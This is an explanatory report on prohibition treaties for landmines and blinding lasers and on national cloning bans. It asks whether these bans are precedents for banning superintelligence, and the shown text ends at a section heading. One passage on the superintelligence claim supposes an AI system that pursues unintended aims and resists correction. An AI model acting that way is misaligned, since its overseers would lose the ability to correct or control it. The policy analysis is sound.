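# Prohibition treaties for technologies judged impossible to make safe or humane, and whether they are precedents for banning superintelligence

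## The three bans and the claim made about them

Many governments have adopted outright bans on anti-personnel landmines, laser weapons that blind soldiers, and the cloning of human beings to produce children. They banned the two weapons by treaty in the 1990s and cloning mainly through national laws. Some people who want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, see these bans as precedents. They argue that in each case influential bodies concluded that nothing engineers or doctors could do would make the technology acceptable, and that governments then banned it. They think AI policy should now take the same course.

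In this report, a prohibition forbids a technology outright, while a regulation permits it under conditions. The law of war contains both. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of that law, lists anti-personnel mines among the weapons that can be unlawful altogether, and air-dropped incendiary weapons among those that armies may not use in certain situations (ICRC 2017).

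### What the bans forbid

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans these mines. According to its website, states adopted the text in Oslo in 1997, began signing it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December of that year, and were bound by it from 1 March 1999, when it entered into force. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 122 signatories on the two days in Ottawa. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer the mines. It must also destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, and it may not opt out of individual clauses. The convention now has 162 parties. The United States, China and Russia never joined, and five European states near Russia have recently left.

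The ban on blinding lasers is narrower. Protocol IV, which states adopted in Vienna on 13 October 1995, forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not cover the many military lasers that measure distance or mark targets and may blind someone by accident, and it does not forbid making the banned weapons. Louise Doswald-Beck, then deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, followed the negotiations closely. She reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that ten states wanted to outlaw production and four objected, arguing that this would require verification, a way for parties to check each other's compliance. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998 (vLex, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*) and had 111 parties in March 2025 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*).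 It is the standard example of a pre-emptive ban, one adopted before a technology is in wide use. Doswald-Beck calls it the first prohibition of a weapon before its use in battle since 1868.

Reproductive cloning means making a child who is genetically a near copy of an existing person, by moving the nucleus of a body cell into an egg and bringing the resulting embryo to birth. Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, makes embryos the same way for study or for cells, with no intention of a birth. No worldwide treaty covers either. Governments tried to write one at the United Nations but failed, and in 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The bans that exist are mostly in national laws. Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated survey by an American advocacy group that favours such bans, counts about 46 countries with a formal ban, less than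 a quarter of the world's total. In Europe, a 1998 Council of Europe protocol also prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another. National laws differ over research cloning. France, Germany and Canada forbid making any cloned embryos, while Britain authorised it for medical research in 2001 and still bans reproductive cloning.

### Two tests in the law of war

The two weapons bans rest on older, more general rules, one of which concerns soldiers. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law cites Rule 70 of the ICRC's 2005 compilation of customary law (law that arises from the general practice of states and applies even to those that have signed no treaty on the point). The rule forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". It says "unnecessary" because killing and wounding enemy soldiers is lawful in war. The ICRC's *Unnecessary suffering*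 explains that the rule is meant to balance humanity against military necessity. A weapon fails the test when the injury it causes goes beyond what the military purpose calls for. The legal test therefore includes the weapon's military utility, meaning how much it helps the forces that use it compared with their alternatives.

This rule gave campaigners language and a reason to seek a ban on blinding laser weapons, but it did not produce one by itself. The same ICRC entry oversimplifies the history by presenting the restrictions on laser weapons as a direct result of the rule. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that teaches humanitarian law, describes the rule's meaning as unclear despite the ICRC's attempts to give it objective criteria. The experts whom the ICRC convened in April 1991 could not agree on whether blinding soldiers with lasers already broke the rule, although the great majority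 wanted a specific treaty. Doswald-Beck adds that many officials found it hard to accept any limit on the damage an army may do to enemy soldiers during combat, and opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

The other test is distinction, the duty to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only combatants and other military objectives. The ICRC's Rule 71 applies this duty to weapons. It forbids those that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that a user cannot aim them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. Mines are clearly hard to reconcile with this rule, because a pressure fuse responds to the weight of a soldier or a child and may keep doing so for decades after the war has ended. The Ottawa Convention's preamble invokes both distinction and the principle on suffering.

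A blinding laser has no such problem, because the beam goes where the soldier points it. This made the ICRC's task harder. Governments readily accepted in principle that civilians deserve protection from weapons, but the laser was a precise, non-lethal device whose expected victims were troops. Neither test applies to cloning, where the law draws on medical ethics and ideas of human dignity.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

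Protocol IV is part of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). UNODA describes the convention's purpose as banning or restricting particular weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions. The rules on weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

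CCW meetings decide by consensus, so any party present can block a text by objecting. At the last preparatory meeting before the 1995 conference, the United States was the only delegation to oppose having a laser protocol at all, and its objection alone could have stopped the protocol. The Pentagon announced a change of policy on 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened.

The consensus rule had the opposite effect on landmines. The parties could not agree on a total ban, and in May 1996 they adopted Amended Protocol II, whose rules "regulate, but do not ban" the use of mines, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*. Governments that wanted a prohibition then left the forum and wrote the Ottawa Convention among themselves. They got the text they wanted, but the largest military powers did not sign it. A state can reasonably defend the consensus rule if it prefers a weak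 agreement that includes those powers to a strong one without them. Every proposal for a new ban raises the same choice.

It came up most recently in November 2026, over weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Early in the week, a clear majority at the CCW's review conference in Geneva backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording then changed. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative parts in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. During Friday night, the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had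 been removed. Løvold plainly sides with the majority, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same outcome. An expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks.

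A drone can pick its own targets with quite modest software, so such weapons are a separate issue from superintelligence. The episode is still relevant because it shows how a procedural rule can hold up a measure that most participating governments support.

### Three ways of lacking a credible fix

A technical fix is a change to a technology, or a defence or treatment against it, that is meant to remove the harm while keeping the technology in use. A credible fix is one that policymakers believe will work in real use, not only in tests. The self-destructing mine, or smart mine, shows why the distinction matters. It is designed to blow itself up after a set time, often with a battery that runs down as a backup, so that in theory nothing dangerous remains when the fighting moves on. In practice some of these mines become duds, munitions that fail to explode or destroy themselves as designed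 and remain on the ground. Amended Protocol II relies on this fix, requiring anti-personnel mines outside fenced, marked and monitored areas to destroy and deactivate themselves. The Ottawa Convention makes no exception for such mines. Within two years, then, one treaty accepted the device as a credible fix and the other did not. Whether a fix is credible depends on what policymakers believe, and their beliefs can be mistaken or self-interested.

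Technologies can lack a credible fix for different reasons. The division below is this reference's own and does not appear in the treaties or laws.

Blinding lasers are designed to blind, so an engineer could not remove the harm without removing the weapon. The judgement that they cannot be made humane therefore comes close to following from their definition. Only defence or treatment could have reduced the harm, and the ICRC argued that neither was available. It explained in a 1994 brochure for governments and the press why no protection against the beam was possible, and the injury destroys parts of the retina that doctors cannot repair.

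Landmines harm civilians as a by-product, and engineering does not reduce that harm enough in the field. Armies lay mines to slow an enemy or protect a position, and would lose nothing if the mines reliably spared civilians. Whether a design is good enough therefore depends on evidence about failure rates, on how soldiers lay and record minefields, and on how much remaining harm a government will tolerate. Reasonable people can interpret that evidence differently, and a government that feels threatened may tolerate more harm.

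Cloning is different again because the harm comes from an immature technique. Attempts in animals have produced many failed pregnancies and sick newborns, and human attempts would expose women and children to the same risks. Techniques sometimes improve, so if safety were the only objection, the fitting response would be a moratorium, which is a ban that ends or is reviewed on a set date or when a stated condition is met. But many opponents of reproductive cloning would object even to a perfectly safe procedure, which makes it harder to tell how much of the ban rests on the lack of a way to make cloning safe.

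### The claim about superintelligence

Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, and not act against people's interests. The concern is that a superintelligent system, far more capable than the people overseeing it, could pursue an unintended aim and resist correction, and that those people might not get a second attempt. Some proposed laws define superintelligence by what a system can do and others by how developers build it, and the definition determines which research a ban would stop. In this report's terms, alignment research seeks a technical fix, which would remove the danger and keep the technology. Those who would move effort from alignment to prohibition believe that no credible fix will arrive in time, or that none is possible. A ban adopted now would be pre-emptive, as Protocol IV was.

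The appeal to precedent contains three separate claims, and any of them could be false while the others were true.

The first is the historical claim that in each of the three cases an influential body judged that no technical fix would make the technology acceptable. General revulsion is not enough to establish this. The record has to show that someone considered the possible remedies and rejected them before the ban, not afterwards as a justification.

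The second claim is that this judgement put the bans on the agenda, the short list of problems that governments or international bodies are actively working on at a given time. There are rival explanations. Doswald-Beck reports that states called the 1995 conference because of an outcry over the effects of landmines, and that it covered lasers only because Sweden kept pressing for it. If the bans reached the agenda mainly because people saw the victims, or because one government was determined, then governments might for years ignore a well-founded judgement that superintelligence cannot be made safe.

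The third claim is that the reasoning carries over to AI. History alone cannot establish this, because it depends on how closely superintelligence resembles the three technologies in the respects that mattered. The legal tests behind the two weapons bans apply to means of warfare, and most advanced AI is not a weapon. The comparison also depends on what kind of fix is missing. Alignment might be like self-destructing mines, which work in trials but fail too often in use, or like cloning techniques at the time of the first bans, when nobody could say how much they would improve.

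## Landmines: how self-destructing mines were rejected and a total ban adopted

When governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, a technical fix, the self-destructing mine, was already in service. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), the US Army told a conference in 1995 that every anti-personnel mine it had bought since 1974 was self-destructing. American officials held that such mines left nothing dangerous behind, and wanted the law to permit them while restricting older mines, which can stay live for decades. The governments that wrote the Ottawa Convention refused. Their reasons matter to anyone who cites the treaty as a precedent, because banning a technology whose makers have a fix that passes its tests is different from banning one that nobody knows how to fix.

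### A mine with a timer and a battery

The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed American mine use in the 1991 Gulf War. Its report, *Military Operations* (2002), quotes a 1998 Army field manual on how self-destructing mines work. Aircraft, artillery shells or ground dispensers scatter the mines over the surface. Each mine needs two signals at launch before it will arm. One is usually physical, such as the spin of the shell, and the other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct clock. A short delay lets the mine come to rest and the dispenser leave the area. The mine then runs a self-test, and about one in 200 fails it and explodes at once. The others stay active until somebody sets them off or their time runs out.

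Most American types can be set to self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The mines begin to explode when 80% of the period has passed, so a four-hour mine may go off after three hours and twelve minutes. If the timer fails, the battery still runs flat within 120 days and the fuse loses power. The mine still contains its explosive, but the fuse can no longer set it off.

The Pentagon put the reliability of the timer at 99.99%, or one failure in 10,000, and that of the battery backup above 99.999%. By 2002 it had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and it reported that none had remained live. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998) had earlier reported that, of 32,000 mines tested, one missed its self-destruct time, by an hour. If 67,000 tests leave no live mine, there is 95% confidence that the true rate is below about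 one in 22,000. This assumes that mines in the field go through the same conditions as the tested mines, and most of the argument was about that assumption.

### What the 1996 protocol asked for

In May 1996, the parties to the CCW made self-destruction a legal requirement for some mines, at a much lower standard than the Pentagon claimed to meet. Under the Technical Annex of Amended Protocol II, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines laid outside guarded and marked areas must destroy themselves within 30 days, and the timer and battery together must have disabled 99.9% by 120 days. At the closing meeting, Croatia's delegate regretted that negotiators had lowered the first figure to 90% (United Nations, *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting*, 1996). States could also delay complying with the technical standards for up to nine years. The Swiss delegate calculated that, with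 two or three more years before the protocol entered into force, some rules would not apply for 11 or 12 years.

The ICRC study used a different standard, 99.6%, the clearance rate that humanitarian deminers achieve. If mines self-destruct less reliably than that, deminers must search the ground as slowly and expensively as they would for ordinary mines. The table applies each rate to 10,000 mines.

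| Standard or claim | Rate | Result for 10,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II, timer, by day 30 | 90% | Up to 1,000 have not blown up |
| Amended Protocol II, timer and battery together, by day 120 | 99.9% | Up to 10 can still work as mines |
| Humanitarian clearance standard | 99.6% | Up to 40 live mines remain |
| Pentagon claim for the timer | 99.99% | 1 has not blown up |
| US Army field manual of 1998, timer | 95–98% | 200 to 500 have not blown up |

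On paper, the 1996 rules are stricter than the clearance standard by day 120, when they allow 10 live mines and the standard allows 40. They do not meet the standard at day 30, when as many as 1,000 mines may still be on the ground with working batteries. But no physical or electronic limit prevented a mine from eventually satisfying the ICRC, and American mines would have done so within hours or days if the Pentagon's figures held in war.

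The battery does much more to prevent injuries than to give people back their land. If an army uses mines that only just comply, up to 1,000 will remain unexploded after four months, of which 990 are dead and 10 are live. A farmer cannot tell them apart, and a deminer has to find and destroy all 1,000.

### Why a good test record was not enough

Brigadier Patrick Blagden, a former British combat engineer and UN demining adviser, wrote the main text of the ICRC study, subtitled *Friend or Foe?* He accepted that timers backed by batteries would make a very high share of mines harmless if nearly all mines had them, factories kept strict quality control and soldiers laid the mines correctly. He doubted these conditions would hold.

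His doubts about soldiers rested on how mines are used in war. Manufacturers calculate failure rates from the reliability of a mine's components, but an aircrew may release the mines at the wrong height or speed, or somebody may set the fuse wrongly, and then the mine may not destroy itself. Blagden had come across badly delivered mines while working on clearance in Kuwait. The GAO later collected similar warnings from the American services' own manuals that the mines become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces, and that between 5% and 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges.

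In 26 conflicts since 1940, Blagden found few instances in which armies had used anti-personnel mines as the law or their own doctrine required. Troops under fire seldom mapped minefields accurately. When troops marked minefields, villagers often took the posts and wire for housing or livestock pens and used the plastic signs as roof tiles. These findings are not direct evidence about electronic fuses, but they show how armies had treated earlier rules meant to make mines safe, and it is reasonable to expect them to treat new rules in much the same way.

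Blagden pointed out that no government had proposed a system for enforcing production standards in factories, and that many had opposed checks even on suspected illegal use. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had a good reply, at least about the battery. A mine that relies on a battery tends to fail safely, because a badly made battery dies early. This makes the protocol's 120-day figure easier to believe than its 30-day figure, since a badly made timer does not fail safely.

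The supply of old mines was a harder objection to answer. A long-lived mine could cost as little as $3, and stockpiles around the world held an estimated 100 million of them. Blagden expected poor armies and insurgents to keep buying them whatever richer armies did. He thought industrialised countries would probably make self-destructing mines and other countries would make conventional ones. At the closing meeting in Geneva, Mexico's delegate complained that the rules on self-destruction eliminated cheap mines and encouraged expensive ones. Governments that could not make the new fuses had reason to distrust a rule that banned their mines but allowed those of the United States.

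The Senate committee's majority drew the opposite lesson from the same facts, arguing that if long-lived mines caused the harm, states should help each other replace them. South Korea wanted to exchange about a million hand-laid mines for American artillery mines that destroy themselves after four hours, but the United States' own export moratorium blocked the exchange. There were also signs in Geneva that regulation could change behaviour. According to the United Nations record, Pakistan's delegate said that his government had frozen a programme for remotely delivered mines that would not have met the new standards, and China announced a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines that fell short of them. A protocol with stricter figures and no nine-year deferral might have achieved more than its critics allowed, but nobody tried one.

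Other objections would have applied even if the timers had worked perfectly. A self-destructing mine is as indiscriminate as any other while it is active, which could be 30 days under the protocol, and an army may lay fresh mines as the old ones expire. No one can accurately map mines scattered from the air, which is why India wanted to prohibit all remotely delivered mines. The officers who endorsed the ICRC study predicted that such mines would almost certainly cause vastly more civilian casualties, whether or not they self-destructed. This prediction assumed that easier delivery would lead armies to use far more mines. Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* likewise argues that smart mines may be safer than ordinary ones but are still not safe, and take just as long to clear.

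In a message to the closing meeting, the UN Secretary-General went further and rejected the attempt to separate smart mines from bad ones. He held that "no mechanism, no contraption" could legitimise a weapon that caused such random suffering. Some opponents of self-destructing mines thought the mechanism would fail, but his objection was a moral one to mines as a class, and tests showing that the mechanism worked would not have answered it.

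### The duds in Kuwait

The most detailed evidence from a real war comes from Kuwait. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American clearance company, recorded it in a report for the US Army under a 1992 contract. The GAO did not compare the company's counts with the official failure rate until 2002, nearly five years after states signed the treaty, so the comparison cannot have influenced the negotiators. They did have a rougher figure from the 1996 ICRC study, which cites an American clearance contractor in Kuwait who reported that some 1,700 mines had failed to destroy themselves on time.

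American forces told the GAO that they had used about 118,000 mines in the Gulf War, all of them self-destructing. The Pentagon's claimed failure rate implied about 12 failures. Conventional Munitions Systems, which Kuwait had hired to clear one of the battlefield's seven sectors, reported finding 1,977 of the mines there, or 1.7% of all those American forces said they had used. The GAO could not obtain comparable figures for the other six sectors or for Iraq.

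The Pentagon called the company's data unreliable. Its strongest point was that the company listed 746 RAAMs, an artillery-delivered anti-tank mine, when American forces had recorded firing only 432. It also complained of misidentified ordnance and confused names, and said the auditors had mixed up mines with other unexploded munitions. Several of its own experts said instead that soldiers might have misused the mines, that the true dud rate might be higher than the official one, or that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they recorded. The auditors replied that the Pentagon had supplied no alternative data, and that its own programme manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged the recording thorough and accurate. The auditors had not themselves examined the evidence behind the company's counts.

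The discrepancy over RAAM remains unresolved, but even without any artillery-delivered mines, the company reported far more duds than a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce. The Gator, an air-dropped type, accounted for 116,770 of the mines used. At that rate, about 12 Gators would have failed in the whole theatre of war, but the company reported 1,046 Gator duds in its sector alone.

A better defence of the mines is that a dud is not always live. In a test of another American system, the Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed. Of those 66, 24 had never armed and so were not hazardous, and only one was a dud that could have exploded. In Gator trials, about 5% of the anti-personnel mines and 3% of the anti-tank mines that survived the landing did not arm. If the same shares applied in the Gulf War, roughly 4,000 Gators would have lain on the ground unarmed, far more than the company found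 in its sector. The Kuwaiti count is therefore compatible with armed mines having destroyed themselves about as reliably as the Pentagon said, and the comparison of 12 with 1,977 is weaker evidence than it seems of how many live mines the war left behind.

It does not prove the Pentagon right either. The GAO interviewed seven former staff of the company, retired American servicemen who nearly all had long experience in bomb disposal. Clearance teams had treated the duds as hazardous, and some of the staff believed they had seen Gators explode more than a year after the war with no apparent trigger, possibly because of the desert heat. According to the Army's own manual, no mines should remain after the set time, yet 2% to 5% fail to self-destruct as intended, which is 200 to 500 times the Pentagon's official rate. Bomb disposal teams waited 22 days before approaching Gator duds and then normally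 blew them up where they lay. Returning civilians would also have had good reason to treat duds as live.

### What soldiers thought the mines were worth

The dispute over reliability was also about military utility, since a dangerous weapon can stay in use if armies cannot do without it. In January 1994 the ICRC held a meeting of military experts in Geneva. The ICRC's report, *Symposium d'experts militaires sur l'utilité militaire des mines antipersonnel*, explains that participants at an earlier meeting had asked for a thorough examination of how armies used the mines and what might replace them. The experts unanimously regarded the mine as a legitimate weapon for which they knew of no viable alternative, and they blamed the humanitarian problem on irregular forces in civil wars.

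In February 1996 the ICRC convened a second group, of active and retired officers from eight countries, to discuss Blagden's study. This group was also unanimous, but it concluded the opposite, that the limited military utility of the mines was "far outweighed" by their consequences and that governments should urgently prohibit them. By August 1997 the ICRC could list 55 officers from 19 countries who endorsed this view, including General Sir Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the Gulf War.

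The 1994 and 1996 experts had different roles and different evidence, so the contrast between their conclusions doesn't show that the military profession changed its mind. The 1994 experts represented their countries and spoke about the practice of their own armies. Those of 1996 took part in a personal capacity, at the invitation of the ICRC, which had called for a total ban two years earlier. The first group argued from classical doctrine, while the second had Blagden's survey of actual wars, which the ICRC had commissioned because no other study of the question was available. Blagden found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome, but many weapons that soldiers value would fail that test. The more specific findings are more useful. Infantry had advanced through minefields and accepted the losses, and the officers in the 1996 group saw little historical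 evidence that anti-personnel mines did much to protect anti-tank mines, which was the purpose the Pentagon stressed most.

The American chiefs of staff disagreed. They told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that, according to their modelling, an enemy needed nearly ten times as long to get through an anti-tank minefield if anti-personnel mines were scattered in it. The Pentagon estimated that without the mines, or any substitute for them, American casualties would rise by 15% in the first phase of a war in the Persian Gulf region and by as much as 35% in parts of Europe. Several retired generals doubted the reasoning behind these projections. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, had said in 1993 that American mines killed more Americans than they did anybody else. Lieutenant General James Hollingsworth, who had commanded troops in Korea, thought that scattering mines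 there, smart or not, would be disastrous, because there would likely be crowds of refugees and the army itself would need to move.

The Gulf War did not settle this argument. The committee's report describes the Gator as having protected the flanks of American forces. Supporters of the mines called them indispensable, and the war was their largest recent use. But when the GAO asked the Pentagon for evidence that any of the 118,000 mines had killed an enemy soldier, destroyed equipment or restricted enemy movement, it received none. Some American commanders had been reluctant to use mines on ground their own troops might need to cross. The lack of a record is weak evidence that the mines failed, because a minefield that keeps an enemy away leaves no wreckage.

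The order of events matters for the historical claim behind the argument from precedent. The ICRC decided in February 1994 that a total ban was the only realistic solution, a month after its first group of experts had called the mines irreplaceable and two years before Blagden's study. It made the decision after a series of expert meetings, and attributed it to the growing number of mine victims in its hospitals and the severity of their injuries. It made its detailed case against self-destructing mines later, to support a position it already held. But that case was in print more than a year before governments adopted the ban, so the treaty's supporters did not make up the rejection of this fix afterwards.

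### From Geneva to Ottawa

Few delegates were happy with Amended Protocol II when it was adopted in Geneva on 3 May 1996. Johan Molander, the Swedish diplomat who presided, told them that a total ban was the only viable long-term solution, but that most states probably did not yet favour one. Ireland's delegate described the protocol as the limit of what consensus could produce. Switzerland accepted it because inadequate rules that bound everyone seemed better than none. Many of the governments that adopted the protocol wanted a ban and settled for what they could get, so its reliance on self-destructing mines does not show that they all believed in the device.

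At the same meeting, Canada's delegate confirmed that governments and campaigners who supported a ban were invited to Ottawa. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe what followed. Both worked in the ICRC's legal division and were members of its delegation at the final negotiations, so this is an insider account from the side that won. Fifty states took part fully in the Ottawa meeting of October 1996, and 24 more sent observers. Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy used his closing speech to invite all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Most of those present had no warning. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a worldwide ban, and diplomats widely considered the May protocol the strictest agreement possible.

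Axworthy's deadline sped up the negotiations, and moving them out of the CCW meant that governments that wanted to keep their mines could no longer block a ban. They could only stay away or try to persuade the others. Within weeks, Austria circulated a first draft that borrowed from the CCW negotiations and the 1992 convention on chemical weapons and already contained the full set of prohibitions. In December the UN General Assembly urged states to pursue a ban, by 157 votes to none with 10 abstentions. Representatives of 111 governments discussed the Austrian text in Vienna in February 1997, and Austria issued a revised draft in March. Germany then hosted a meeting on verification, where governments divided between those that wanted detailed inspections and those that, like the ICRC, gave priority to a clear rule.

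In June, 156 states met in Brussels and 97 of them signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. Only states that signed could vote at the final conference, which opened in Oslo on 1 September 1997. The Norwegian hosts' rules allowed two-thirds of those present to decide if consensus proved impossible. The states writing the treaty had therefore already agreed on its main point, and no single one of them could block it. The conference finished in less than the three weeks planned. Maslen and Herby credit political will, the chairmanship of the South African ambassador Jakob Selebi and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, without mentioning reliability rates.

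The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's majority saw the same arrangements as a defect, complaining that few delegations included military representatives, that campaigners had set the tone, and that the conference could not seriously consider national security. This account is partisan too, but the criticism has some force, because a conference open only to governments that have already endorsed a ban is poorly suited to finding out whether a fix might work.

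### What the Oslo conference refused

The United States joined the negotiations late and made five demands. It wanted an exception for Korea, where its war plans relied on mines to slow a North Korean advance on Seoul. It worded this as a general exemption for states serving in a United Nations command that had concluded an armistice, but only Korea fitted that description. It also wanted to keep its mixed systems, canisters that scatter anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines meant to stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines. An Air Force Gator canister holds 72 anti-tank and 22 anti-personnel mines. Finally, it wanted a delay of up to nine years in applying some of the rules, an easier right of withdrawal and stronger verification.

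The conference discussed the Korean exception at great length and rejected it. The proposal on mixed systems got no support, even from Australia and South Korea. According to the committee's report, the conference also rejected the nine-year delay, but Maslen and Herby write that delegates considered a general transition period and dropped it because it would not have been enough to bring the United States in. The Americans had modest success only on verification, where they worked with Germany.

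None of the five demands was simply to exempt mines that destroy themselves. The administration argued instead that an anti-personnel mine packed with anti-tank mines was no longer an anti-personnel mine. The Senate committee's majority, which strongly favoured smart mines, called this indefensible. In its view, American diplomats had made progress in Oslo only when they explained that the mines would destroy themselves, and they lost that progress near the end by deleting the self-destruction requirement from their own proposal. As then worded, the exemption would have let any country scatter hundreds of long-lived, undetectable mines from a canister as long as it contained one anti-tank mine. Self-destruction may have had a worse hearing in Oslo than it deserved, partly because of the way the United States, its main sponsor, presented it.

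Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited exclusively to combatants. Engineers could then have made mines legal again by designing ones that met this standard. According to Maslen and Herby, the other delegations did not approve the proposal, "in part at least" because they believed that no such mine existed or was under development. This refusal is the clearest link between the lack of a technical fix and the wording of the treaty. Maslen and Herby do not give the other reasons, but one likely reason is that a state wanting to keep its mines could have claimed that they qualified. The same concern had come up over the 1996 protocol, which defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The ICRC feared that governments would claim another primary purpose for their mines, and the Oslo text left out the word "primarily".

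The finished convention contains no reliability figure and no clause that would allow safer mines. It bans mines that are set off by their victims, whether they last four hours or forty years. A directional mine that a soldier fires by remote control remains lawful, but the same mine with a tripwire does not. Anti-vehicle mines also remain lawful, including those with devices that explode when somebody tampers with them. The Senate majority considered these a serious humanitarian danger that the treaty had ignored. Austria's first draft justified the prohibition by calling the mines excessively injurious and indiscriminate. The drafters removed this from the rule after some governments objected that it implied they had already been breaking the law.

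Several terms soften the treaty's absolute language. States may keep the minimum number of mines they need to train deminers, which some governments took to mean one or two thousand. A country with too many mines to clear in ten years can ask for extensions of up to ten years at a time. A state may also leave on six months' notice, though not while it is fighting a war, and several European states have recently done so. Parties must report each year on their stocks and progress, and those able to help must assist with clearance and the care of victims. The treaty also bans developing the mines, which according to Maslen and Herby was a first for a humanitarian law treaty. This means a party cannot keep working on a better anti-personnel mine in the hope that the others will eventually accept it.

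The United States stayed out of the treaty and kept its self-destructing mines, but it did not plan to rely on them indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines* (1998) reports that the administration aimed to sign in 2006 if alternatives to anti-personnel mines were available by then.

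## Blinding lasers: a ban on a weapon whose purpose was the harm

Blinding lasers never had a technical fix as good as the self-destructing mine. Defenders of the weapon could point to protective goggles and to beams meant only to dazzle, but the objections to both are based mostly on optics and anatomy, not on how soldiers behave. The technical judgement that the weapon could not be made safe or humane is therefore firmer than it was for mines. That judgement may not have done much to persuade governments, because many supporters of the ban objected to blinding people on purpose, whether or not eyes could be protected.

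### What the beam does to an eye

The eye focuses incoming light on the retina, the layer of light-sensitive cells at the back. A laser beam is so narrow and regular that the eye can concentrate it on a tiny spot. According to a legal opinion by US Army lawyers, which the ICRC later reprinted as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), this increases the energy per unit of area 100,000 times. The ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, a set of answers to sceptical questions, gives a range of 100,000 to 500,000. A beam too weak to harm other parts of the body can therefore destroy the centre of the retina.

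Whether a laser blinds also depends on its wavelength. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, explains that visible and near-infrared light, between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres, passes through the front of the eye and reaches the retina. Light outside that band mostly damages the cornea, which is extremely painful but less likely to blind. The rangefinder on the American M1 tank, which measures distance, can blind someone because it works at 1,064 nanometres, well inside the band.

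The retina turns laser light into heat, which coagulates the blood vessels or tears the tissue apart. *Blinded by the Light* (McCall, 1997) quotes a researcher who had an accident with a laboratory laser, heard a pop inside the eye and then saw streams of blood. Most victims would keep some sight but lose the centre of their vision, and with it the ability to read, drive or aim a rifle. Doswald-Beck adds that a powerful military laser can also blind a person completely.

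At one kilometre the beam is at least 50 centimetres wide, so a soldier can sweep it across a group of people without aiming at anyone's eyes. Binoculars make the injury worse because they direct more of the light into the eye.

Surgeons cannot repair a burnt central retina, and no prosthesis replaces sight. An operation may help if the burn is nearer the edge, but according to the ICRC it must happen within about 48 hours, in a sterile theatre with sophisticated equipment. Few armies could provide that near a front line. Specialists who met at the ICRC's invitation in 1990 estimated that if only half the casualties needed a vitrectomy, an operation to remove the gel inside the eye, one surgeon would have more than a month's work.

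### Why goggles were no answer

Protective goggles block the wavelengths they are built for, so they work well against an army's own lasers, whose wavelengths are known and fixed. The M1 tank's manual, for example, tells everyone working in front of its rangefinder to wear them. But an enemy can choose another wavelength. Even a portable laser can fire on several wavelengths at once or run through a series of them in less than a second, and goggles that blocked every wavelength would leave the wearer unable to see.

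Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that British ground troops had protective goggles in the 1991 Gulf War, as did German pilots flying over Iraq. The US Army's lawyers counted on such equipment in 1988 when they wrote that soldiers could reduce laser injuries, as they could reduce injuries from chemical weapons. That was probably true of lasers whose wavelengths were known. But the beam is silent and usually invisible, and it can blind in a millionth of a second, so a soldier who is not already wearing the right goggles has no time to put them on. An attacker can also use a flash of light to make people look towards the laser. Some experts suggested that soldiers wear an eyepatch to save one eye. Civilians and the soldiers of poorer armies would probably have had no protection.

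The other possible fix was a weaker laser that dazzled people for a few minutes without lasting damage. But a laser strong enough to dazzle at a distance will blind at closer range. A modest amount of light dazzles the eye at night, when it is sensitive, but daylight use requires so much more that retinal damage is likely. The ICRC considered deliberate, temporary blinding virtually impossible in battle. In September 1995 Human Rights Watch, which wanted a broad ban, reported more cautiously that experts disagreed about what current or future technology could do. This fix was the most promising, and the treaty allows for it by forbidding only weapons meant to blind permanently. *HRW questions US laser programs blinding laser weapon ban becomes international law* (1998) warned that dazzlers might be blinding weapons in disguise.

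### Four meetings of experts

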